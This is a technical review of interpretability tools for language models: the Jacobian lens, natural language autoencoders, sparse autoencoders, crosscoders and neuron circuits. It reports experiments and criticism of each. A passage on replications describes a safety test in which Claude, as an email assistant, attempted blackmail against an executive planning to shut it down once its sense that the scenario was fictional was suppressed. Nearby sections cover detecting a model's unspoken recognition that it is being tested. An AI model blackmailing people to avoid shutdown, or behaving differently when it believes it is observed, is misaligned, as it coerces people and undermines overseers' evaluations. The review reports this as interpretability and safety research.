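Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. After the swap, it answers 6. Across 50 two-step factual prompts, swapping the intermediate for a random alternative of the same kind produced the answer that matched the alternative in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

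Swapping the intermediate ("spider") took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer ("8"), which suggests that the model computes the answer from the intermediate. If these swaps worked instead because the vectors for "spider" and "8" happen to overlap, both should take effect at the same depth.

In a broader test, swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, so several later computations seem to use the same direction. However, across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the number swaps did. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens vector, so the lens may have the wrong direction for small numbers, or the model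 may handle them elsewhere.

### Removing the lens directions

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so some combination of them can express any state of the stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that are nonnegative combinations of a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions would explain.

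The part of the stream in the J-space is small but has a disproportionate effect. For 90 two-step prompts, the researchers built a vector for each unspoken intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the stream over prompts that imply the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average over all concepts. Typically, only 10 to 15% of the vector's variance lay in the J-space. Swapping that part alone changed the answer as intended on 61% of prompts. Swapping the rest did so on 28%, and on only 6% when they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values.

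They then removed J-space content by deleting the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for tokens among the model's ten most likely outputs. With the widest band, accuracy on multi-step questions fell to nearly zero. Scores hardly changed on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification, grammaticality judgements and extracting answers from a passage. Performance on summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

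Gurnee and colleagues conclude that models use the J-space for flexible reasoning but not for routine processing. Performance also fell on TriviaQA, which mostly tests simple factual recall, so the results don't fit this division perfectly. The affected tasks require the model to produce an answer, whereas many of the unaffected ones require choosing or copying it. J-lens vectors are by construction the directions that make a model output particular words, so some of the damage may be to word production rather than reasoning. Sparing the most likely next tokens reduces this problem but does not cover words that the model would output later.

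A more controlled experiment supports their distinction. They showed the model eight passages and, for each one, replaced the J-lens vector for its language with the vector for another language. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in all the tasks, including those the swap did not affect. A word can therefore appear in a readout even when the model does not use it for the task.

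### What the Jacobian lens misses

The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Claude continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke them at about the right column, which requires some count of characters, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked directly for the line's length, the model gave it and numbers did appear.

Such gaps arise partly because each J-lens vector stands for a single token, so "blackmail" shows up only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried a "template lens", which derives a direction for each of about 12,700 common words from the average activation just before the model would say that word. It handled words of several tokens about as well as short ones, but it sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Even with a complete vocabulary, a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" would not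 show how the concepts relate.

The J-lens's usefulness also depends on the layer. In roughly the first third of the layers, its readouts are mostly noise. The model may not yet have formed concepts that can be expressed in words, or an average derivative across so many layers may be too crude to reveal them. In the last few layers, the readout becomes the next-token prediction.

The J-lens also can't read most of what the stream represents. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens vectors with the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on the same stream. At most about 15% of the latents pointed clearly towards a small set of words without merely promoting the next token. Many of the others tracked syntax or formatting, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

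### Replications and criticism

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) notes that the company invited outside commentary on the paper from neuroscientists, philosophers and interpretability researchers. Much of the public debate was about the comparison with theories of human consciousness, which has little bearing on whether the lens works. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, by one of the invited interpretability researchers, calls the finding significant whether or not that comparison holds. The reviewer's team reproduced the main phenomena on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens fitted on only 25 prompts.

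The reviewer cautions that "France" and "Paris" might share a general direction for Frenchness, in which case swapping one would partly swap the other. The reviewer thinks the depth result on Claude makes this unlikely, but on some Qwen prompts, patching the answer worked about as well as patching the intermediate. The reviewer also points out that most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from including later positions in the average. Versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues respond that even these versions look better in earlier layers, and that their tests may not capture this well.

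In one safety test, Claude acted as an email assistant and could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Deleting the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs and cut the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%. The reviewer's sharpest objection is that the deletion may have worked partly by stopping the model from writing those words, since what a model has written affects what it writes next. The reviewer expects that some of the effect is real, but recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

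An independent replication on GPT-2 failed. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it ranked the token higher at only one of 23 layers, and only barely (220 versus 221). Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no difference. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens was worse at next-token prediction on Claude, so this result alone does not contradict theirs. But in the replication the J-lens was also worse at predicting the next few tokens after that, where averaging over later positions should help. The replication did not test whether the lens finds intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out.

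Another experiment on GPT-2 medium suggests a cause. A few directions in the fitted Jacobian were about ten times as strong as the path that carries the stream forward unchanged, and they favoured punctuation and grammatical words. Replacing $J_\ell$ with $J_\ell + \lambda I$, which blends in the logit lens, improved next-token agreement at every layer and beat the logit lens in the middle of the network. Poor calibration may therefore explain part of the failure, but users should still check a J-lens on each new model, especially a small one.

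### Direct logit attribution

The same readout works on a single component's output. Direct logit attribution takes the vector $c$ that one head or MLP wrote, divides it by the final normalisation's divisor on that text, and multiplies it by $W_U$. Researchers usually compare two candidate tokens, because a component that raises every logit equally does not change the probabilities. For "The keys to the cabinet", the quantity of interest would be

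$$\frac{(w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}) \cdot c}{s}$$

where $w_{\text{are}}$ and $w_{\text{is}}$ are the two rows of $W_U$, with any learned scales folded in, and $s$ is the divisor. Like the contributions to a single logit, these add up exactly to the total.

Direct logit attribution misses every effect that passes through a later layer. Suppose a head writes "the subject is plural" in a direction at right angles to $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$. A later MLP reads that direction and writes a vector that favours "are" by 3. Direct logit attribution credits the MLP with 3 and the head with 0, although without the head the MLP would have written nothing. It can also give too much credit. If a head favours "are" by 2 and a later MLP responds by writing −1.5, the head is still credited with 2, but removing it would reduce the logit difference by only 0.5.

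The J-lens offers a partial remedy, because $W_U J_\ell\, c$ includes the average effect of $c$ through later layers. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the weights of individual heads, including one that attends from British spellings to nearby mentions of Commonwealth countries. The words most strongly associated with that head's query matrix included "colour" and "centre", and those for its value and output matrices included "Australian" and "Canadian". These readouts suggest what the head does in general. Measuring its full effect on a particular text still requires an intervention such as ablation or activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run.

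### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single tokens is a narrow description of a vector with thousands of entries. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the vector in prose instead, using a natural language autoencoder (NLA) made of two language models. The activation verbalizer receives a vector from the residual stream and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two models together to make the rebuilt vector match the original. Slava Chalnev invented the same method independently, according to *how robust are natural language autoencoders*.

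The description is all that the verbalizer passes to the reconstructor, so it must contain information about the activation, but it need not be true. Because the two models train together, the verbalizer could learn to write something false that the reconstructor has learned to convert into the right vector. The robustness study also notes that descriptions are hard to prove wrong. If a description says that a baking recipe is about dogs, it probably doesn't match the model's computation, but we can't rule out that the model represents something to do with dogs.

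Good reconstruction is therefore not enough, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked the descriptions in other ways. They report that the descriptions became more informative over training. Some descriptions suggested that a model recognised a test, and the team checked whether this signal changed as expected when they steered the model towards or away from that recognition. Rewriting test prompts to look like real use reduced the signs of recognition but did not eliminate them.

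Gurnee and colleagues compared the NLA's results with a simple J-lens score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation". Of about 94,000 positions in test transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6, the NLA method flagged 198 as showing unspoken recognition of a test. When a flagged position was paired with an unflagged one, the flagged position had the higher J-lens score about 85% of the time. Agreement between such different methods is some evidence for both, but they could share errors because both depend on how the model represents words.

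They also gave an automated investigator access to one tool at a time and scored it on 18 claims about what a model had represented in six transcripts. The J-lens did about as well as the NLA on four transcripts and much worse on the other two. In one of those two, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, while the J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian at that point. The scoring counted the NLA as correct because the accepted answers came from the NLA study, so the test cannot show which tool was right.

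Gurnee and colleagues also built a more constrained alternative, the oracle lens. It writes short phrases, which a reconstructor, trained beforehand and then frozen, converts into directions. The lens must then rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of those directions. This leaves less room for the phrases to encode information in ways a reader wouldn't recognize, but the oracle lens explains only 31% of the variance, after rescaling, in the activations on which they tested it.

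### From content to computation

All of these tools describe the state of the residual stream. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given the prompt "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens ranked 21 first at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Changing each value in the stream altered the answer at about the depth where the lens had found that value. The readouts show which intermediate results the model computes and in what order.

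They do not show how the model gets from 4 and 17 to 21. On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the J-lens coordinates of 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space. The multiplication was slightly more visible, because the lens found a direction for "doubled" that contributed to 42. Replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. When Gurnee and colleagues used J-lens vectors to diagram how concepts influenced each other, most of the influence on the output passed through the part of the stream that the lens could not translate into words.

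## Splitting the residual stream into features

A lens can describe the residual stream only in words from the model's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the activations alone, so nobody has to choose the features beforehand, and a latent can stand for something that has no name. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) labelled 6,600 residual-stream latents by hand in transformers that process image patches instead of text. The middle layers had latents for the narrow space between two objects and for vanishing points.

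The residual stream is the usual place to train an SAE because it holds everything written so far. An SAE trained after the sixth block of GPT-2 small covers the combined output of the embedding, 72 heads and 6 MLPs, whereas an SAE trained on an MLP's output covers only what that MLP wrote. However, a residual stream latent for "the subject is plural" does not show which components wrote that information.

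### What later layers do with a latent

A cheaper way to name a latent than reading the texts that activate it is to apply the logit lens to its decoder direction, but this often produces meaningless tokens. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, also count how later layers respond, as the Jacobian lens does. If $v$ is the decoder direction of a latent at layer $\ell$, and $J_k$ is the matrix of derivatives of a later attention layer or MLP $k$, they score the vocabulary by

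$$s = W_U\Big[\prod_{k>\ell}(I+J_k)\Big]v$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives $v$, the only term the logit lens uses, plus terms such as $J_k v$, which is what module $k$ adds in response to $v$. A matching formula carries the encoder direction back to the embedding, where it can be used to find the input tokens that should activate the latent.

Lee and colleagues tested both formulas on four small models. For inputs, they took the tokens that most activate a latent in real sentences and checked how many appeared in each method's top 25. Query Lens found 14 to 39% of them, and the better of two logit-lens versions found 2 to 12%. For outputs, they forced the latent on and checked which tokens became more likely. Query Lens found 9 to 15% of these, compared with 6 to 13% for the logit lens. Query Lens is the better method, but it still misses most of the tokens a latent promotes.

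The formula also shows that a latent adds the same vector to the stream for every later module, but the modules respond to it differently. If the vector is (3, 1, 0), a module that reads only the first coordinate receives 3, one that reads only the second receives 1, and one that reads only the third receives 0. Lee and colleagues propose that real modules work like this, each reading from its own low-dimensional subspace, or "channel".

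To test this on GPT-2 small, they took 1,000 decoder directions from each layer, computed the responses of every later layer, and fitted a rank-64 linear map from directions to responses for each of the 66 pairs of layers. The column spaces of maps that ended at the same layer overlapped much more than those of maps that ended at different layers, and the overlap was smaller for destination layers further apart.

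This experiment does not establish separate reading channels, though they remain plausible. It compared the maps' column spaces, which contain the responses and so describe what a layer writes. The row spaces, which correspond to what a layer reads, were not compared. Also, $J_k$ depends on the text and on the layer $k$ but not on where a direction came from, so maps with the same destination approximate the same matrix and should overlap anyway.

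### One direction that dominates the variance

The very large activations at a few tokens do more than slow down training. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models and found that 70 to 99.9% of the stream's variance lay along a single direction. This distorts the standard measure of quality, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If $w_1$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, then

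$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, and the other directions hold so little of the variance that reconstructing them badly adds little to the total error. On Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

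Rankings of latents can be unreliable too. Researchers often rank latents by how much the model's loss rises when they set each one to zero. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs from several random starting points and counted a latent as reproducible if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one from another run. In the five worst-affected models, only 5 to 11% of the 50 top-ranked latents were reproducible, compared with 47 to 63% of all latents.

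For example, an SAE can rebuild the vector (10, 0) with one latent, as 10 × (1, 0), or with two whose vertical parts cancel, as 6.25 × (0.8, 0.6) + 6.25 × (0.8, −0.6). Training does not favour either version in a TopK SAE with latents to spare, and different runs settle on different combinations. Removing the first latent of the pair leaves (5, −3.75), and the uncancelled −3.75 can damage the model, which makes the latent look important. In four models, the parts outside the dominant direction accounted for 88 to 100% of the damage.

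The activations sum to 10 in the first version and 12.5 in the second, so a penalty on their sum favours the single latent. Adding such a penalty on GPT-2 raised the reproducible share of the top 50 latents from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share to between 73% and 99.5%. For an existing SAE, they recommend excluding from the ranking any latent that points even slightly along the dominant direction.

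Dropping the first token is a less reliable fix. It cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing the direction also does not make SAEs stable in general, since only 44 to 68% of latents across whole dictionaries recurred between runs.

### The same feature at every layer

Because features tend to persist in the stream, a separate SAE at each layer has to relearn the same ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with two features that persist through five layers and a third, computed from them, that exists in the last three. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents for these three features.

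Their alternative, the crosscoder, is a single dictionary that reads from and reconstructs many layers at once:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x_\ell + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = W_{dec}^{\ell}\,z + b_{dec}^{\ell}$$

Each latent in a crosscoder has one activation but a separate decoder direction for every layer, so the crosscoder treats a feature as the same across layers if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction changes. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, but with large training budgets it needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Most latents were strongest at one layer and faded on either side. Their directions often changed considerably across layers even where the latents remained strong, which suggests that the layers do more than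 pass features along unchanged.

A long decoder vector at a layer shows that a latent helps to reconstruct that layer, but not that its activation depends on it. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured the dependence directly. They set one layer of the crosscoder's input to zero at a time, recorded the relative change $S_\ell$ in each latent's activation, and computed

$$c = \frac{\sum_\ell S_\ell}{\max_\ell S_\ell}$$

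With eight layers, $c$ ranges from 1, when one layer determines the activation, to 8, when all layers matter equally. On Pythia-410M it averaged about 2, so most of the supposedly cross-layer latents depended on about two layers, although the same ratio computed from decoder lengths was above 7. The crosscoders also did 13 to 18 points worse than ordinary SAEs in classification tests on three of four models.

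Demou and colleagues built every latent's weights from a small set of patterns shared across layers. During training, they also hid each layer from the encoder with 5% probability but still required the decoder to reconstruct it. Together, these changes to the crosscoder roughly doubled $c$ and raised classification scores above those of ordinary SAEs. But the shared patterns alone gave even better classification without raising $c$, so the better scores do not come from latents that span more layers.

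Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, keep a separate dictionary for each layer but remove the repetition before training. They fit a linear map with an offset from one chosen layer to the next, and train the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict:

$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m)$$

The method reconstructs the later layer by applying the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and adding the SAE's output. On four layers of Pythia-1.4B, it explained 78 to 86% of the variance, compared with 82 to 90% for ordinary SAEs, but its dictionaries contained fewer near-duplicate directions.

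The model nevertheless worked better with these reconstructions. When Poduval and colleagues replaced all four layers and gave each SAE a clean input, the residualized SAEs did better at every sparsity level, with a loss of 2.398 at 320 active latents, compared with 2.260 for the intact model. When errors from earlier replacements could reach later SAEs, the residualized SAEs did better only with 160 or more active latents. On Gemma-2-9B, in the same setting, they raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, while ordinary SAEs raised it by 1.59 to 2.37. Ordinary SAEs were usually better, however, for removing a misleading attribute from a classifier on Pythia.

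The method can miss features that are present in the later layer. If the earlier layer predicts a feature well, the later dictionary may have no latent for it. The map also absorbs anything that the layers in between compute linearly, some of which may be new.

### Splitting and absorption

Enlarging a dictionary changes which features it finds. In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small dictionary splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. An SAE with only one latent for countries has to reconstruct every country with the same direction. With fifty, it can match each country's vector more closely and still use one active latent per token. The larger dictionary reconstructs better, but it may no longer have a latent for "country", so we can't count the model's features by counting latents.

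In absorption, the SAE keeps the broad latent, but that latent fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Poduval and colleagues, who include both effects in their evaluation, credit Chanin and colleagues with observing this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "the word is *short*" as two directions of length one at right angles. On the word "short", an SAE could activate one latent for each direction, with a total activation of 2. Or it could learn a single latent for "short" that points halfway between the two directions and activate only that one, at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both solutions give the same reconstruction, but training favours the second because it uses one latent instead of two and incurs a smaller penalty.

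The "starts with S" latent then does not activate on "short", although the model still represents the first letter. A detector based on that latent will miss the word, and removing the latent will not erase the feature from the model's representation of that word. The texts that activate a latent most will not show which cases it misses, because those cases are not among them.

### SAE latents against linear probes

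A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of an activation's entries, with weights fitted to labelled examples. If latents match the model's concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should need less data than a linear probe and be more robust. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a classifier to them.

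They then imagined a researcher who tries several methods on each task and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, this researcher would choose the SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option would slightly lower average test performance. The option also brought no average benefit when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, ordinary probes did at least as well as SAE classifiers when labels were wrong, and generally better on test examples unlike the training data.

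Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, blame the trained dictionaries, not the idea of sparse features. They argue that superposition should put linear probes at a disadvantage. With a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, theory suggests that nonlinear methods can recover the concepts from about 920 dimensions, while linear ones need about 20,000. An SAE's encoder is nonlinear but computes its answer in one fixed step. Classical sparse coding instead searches afresh for the best sparse combination $h$ of dictionary directions $W$ for each activation $y$:

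$$\min_h\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Wh\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

On synthetic data, this search was almost perfect with the true dictionary, even for new combinations of concepts. It did not reach that level with an SAE's dictionary, because many of the learned directions were wrong. On Pythia-70M, sparse coding with a separately learned dictionary was the only unsupervised method to beat probes on the raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets.

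Other synthetic tests also point to faults in SAEs but give less reason to doubt linear probes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that probes averaged an F1 score of 0.974 (combining precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) on the 4,096 most common features, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. However, those probes were not tested on a change in how concepts combine, which is where Barin-Pacela and colleagues expect probes to fail.

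*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compared probes with SAE latents in Boltz-1, a protein-structure model. A probe detected strands, a common protein structure, with an F1 score of 0.82, while the best single latent scored 0.51. A probe on all the latents together recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's performance. This suggests that the SAE kept the information but spread it over several latents, as expected from splitting and absorption. The same SAEs also had a latent for a functional motif missing from a standard protein database, which no probe could have found without labels. Probes are better at detecting known concepts that have labelled examples, while SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label.

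### Links between latents

With a dictionary at every layer, it is tempting to draw arrows from earlier latents to later ones and call the result a circuit. One way to draw them is to record which latents are active together, but two latents can be correlated because both depend on a third. Another is to use derivatives. If $d_i$ is the decoder direction of an earlier latent and $e_j$ the encoder direction of one a block later, the effect of a small change on a given text, while the later latent is active, is

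$$e_j^T(I+J_{MLP})(I+J_{att})\,d_i$$

at a single token position. The derivatives summarise the heads and the MLP at one point and do not show how they work. Take again the neuron that computes ReLU($x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$). At (1, 1) both derivatives are 1, so multiplying each by its input credits the two inputs with 1 each, although the output is only 0.5. At (1, 0) both derivatives are 0, although switching on $x_2$ would raise the output to 0.5. Neither result reveals that the neuron computes an AND.

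The vision study used derivatives of this kind to draw its arrows. It averaged over image patches and did not model attention separately, which kept the diagrams small. On average across diagrams of different sizes, the selected latents accounted for 82 to 94% of the model's score for the correct class. Removing the selected latents at one layer lowered the activations of the selected latents at later layers by about 54%, compared with 31 to 36% for randomly chosen latents. The arrows therefore give real information about influence, but they do not show which head moved the information or what rule an MLP applied to it.

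Crosscoders make the diagrams even simpler, because an arrow can connect a latent in the first layer where it appears to another latent in a much later layer. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the causal steps in these diagrams probably differ from those in the model itself. To find the rule behind an arrow, researchers have to examine the MLPs and attention heads between the two latents.

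## MLP neurons and their weights

When one residual-stream latent affects another through an MLP, that layer's neurons determine how. Individual neurons are a natural unit to examine first because the activation function acts on each one separately, and examining them doesn't require training another network.

### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed treating each neuron as an entry in a memory. They call the neuron's read vector a key, $k_i$, and its write vector a value, $v_i$:

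$$m(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The dot product measures how well the current vector matches the key. The activation function turns poor matches into zero or nearly zero, and the layer adds each value vector $v_i$ scaled by the resulting activation. If $x = (2, -1)$, $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0, 1)$, the dot products are 2 and -1. A ReLU turns these into 2 and 0, so the layer adds $2v_1$ and nothing from the second neuron.

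To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students looked at the 25 text prefixes that activated each neuron most and noted any pattern in at least three of them. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and most prefixes fitted a pattern. The prefixes often shared their last word in the lower layers and more often shared a topic, such as television shows, in the upper layers.

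To study the values, the researchers applied the unembedding matrix to each write vector, as direct logit attribution does, and checked whether the top-ranked word was the one that followed the prefix that activated the neuron most strongly. The two words almost never matched in the first ten layers. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, still low but far above chance (0.0004%). Some neurons fit the memory picture much better. One in layer 15 has a value that favours "each", and "each" was the next word after 68% of its top 50 prefixes, including "But when bees and wasps resemble".

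A single neuron rarely determines the layer's output. On a typical text, 10 to 50% of a layer's neurons were active, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word did not match the top word of any of its neurons.

### Why researchers moved away from neurons

The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. One neuron responded to prefixes ending in "press", many of them about pressing buttons, and to prefixes about the news media. Patterns can overlap, so 3.6 is not a count of unrelated meanings, but it was an early sign that many neurons are polysemantic. A polysemantic neuron's activation does not show which of its patterns is present. Under superposition, a feature may also be spread over many neurons, so that no single neuron represents it.

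Researchers therefore turned to SAEs and transcoders, but the latents these produce can be unstable. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active latents before and after. The overlap (shared latents divided by all latents in either set), averaged across layers, was between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and dictionary. Some of this instability comes from the language model itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of these substitutions. The test did not include neurons, so it does not show that they are more stable.

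### Tracing circuits through neurons

A circuit is a set of components that accounts for a particular behaviour. Many researchers assumed that circuits made of neurons would be much larger than circuits made of SAE latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which have no privileged basis, instead of the neuron activations just before $W_{out}$. Their method of scoring importance was also noisy.

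Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each example paired a sentence such as "The secretaries near the cars" with a version whose subject had the other number. The metric $m$ was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, such as "have" and "has". They chose the highest-scoring neurons on 300 pairs, then set all other neurons to their average activations on 40 new pairs and computed

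$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{none})}$$

where "none" means that every neuron is at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. Running the model with only the circuit's neurons averaged out should give a score near 0, which shows that the circuit has left nothing important out.

Using activations instead of outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better scoring method, RelP, closed the remaining gap with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. With about 200 neurons, both scores were nearly perfect. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly 459,000 neurons at each token position. The attention heads kept working normally throughout, so the 200 neurons account only for the MLPs' part in the task.

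RelP multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by a derivative:

$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}$$

The subscript means that RelP treats attention weights, normalisation divisors and the sigmoid part of each SiLU as constants when it takes the derivative. This removes most of the nonlinearity, but a gated neuron still multiplies two values that depend on the input. If those values are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its derivative credits each with 6, for a total of 12, although the product is only 6. RelP therefore halves the derivatives, which credits each factor with 3.

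The scores then add up correctly from layer to layer, but the equal split is a convention and does not show that the neuron needs both factors. RelP also treats the attention weights as constants, so it gives a neuron no credit for influencing where a head attends.

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, rescaling one "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

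### Small circuits that are hard to read

The Texas example shows that some neurons have a clear role, but the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit. The researchers had also excluded 12 neurons by hand because they were active in every dataset and at many positions. When they traced connections between neurons in the agreement task, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

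Descriptions of individual neurons can also mislead. One of the highest-scoring neurons in the agreement task activates strongly in the negative direction on plural subjects in English. Its automatic description for negative activations begins "direct references to objects or concepts", which misses the grammar. The neuron also activates positively, mainly on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

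In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared neurons directly with SAE latents. The results below are for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. In the description test, a language model summarises what activates a unit and then predicts the unit's activity on new texts. For the last row, one of the researchers judged 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from.

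| Measure | Neurons | Ten most active neurons per token | SAE latents | Neurons in a random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the MLP output explained | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Description test (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Probing with a few units (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.007 |
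| Uninterpretable units out of 50 | 36 | 32 | 35 | Not tested |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs offer little advantage over neurons. The table supports this, but mostly because neither did well. The annotator could not interpret about 70% of the SAE features and about 70% of the neurons. A network with random weights did almost as well as the trained neurons on the description and probing tests. It also scored near zero on absorption, so the trained neurons' low absorption score is weak evidence of quality. Keeping only the ten most active neurons made them easier to describe but left 84% of the output's variance unexplained.

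A small circuit can also fail to describe the task in general. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models, extracting a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task and keeping the top 10% of neurons. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. When the units were whole attention heads and MLPs, the figure was 78 to 89%, depending on the scoring method.

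But the few recurring neurons were specific to their task. Removing them lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's recurring neurons did. For whole heads and MLPs, the difference was at most about 5 points. In Gemma-2-2B, SAE latents behaved much like neurons, so replacing neurons with latents did not solve low reuse.

These circuits were far larger than those of Arora and colleagues. The smallest that Li and Subramani tried contained 1% of all neurons, or more than 2,000, and many of those may barely matter to the task. The circuits could still share a small core of neurons despite low overall reuse. A more worrying result is that RelP and another scoring method chose largely different neurons for the same task, with an average overlap of 0.16.

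### Gated neurons and mixtures of experts

Gating complicates the key-value picture because each neuron has two read vectors, and its activation, $g(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$, can be strongly negative. In SwiGLU, $g$ is the SiLU function. If the gate dot product is 2 and the up dot product is 1.5, the activation is 1.76 × 1.5 = 2.64. If the up dot product is −1.5 instead, the activation is −2.64, and the neuron subtracts a multiple of its write vector from the stream. If the gate dot product is −1 and the up dot product is 1.5, the activation is −0.40, because SiLU gives small negative values for negative inputs. Because the same neuron can either add or subtract its write direction, Arora and colleagues describe its positive and negative activations separately.

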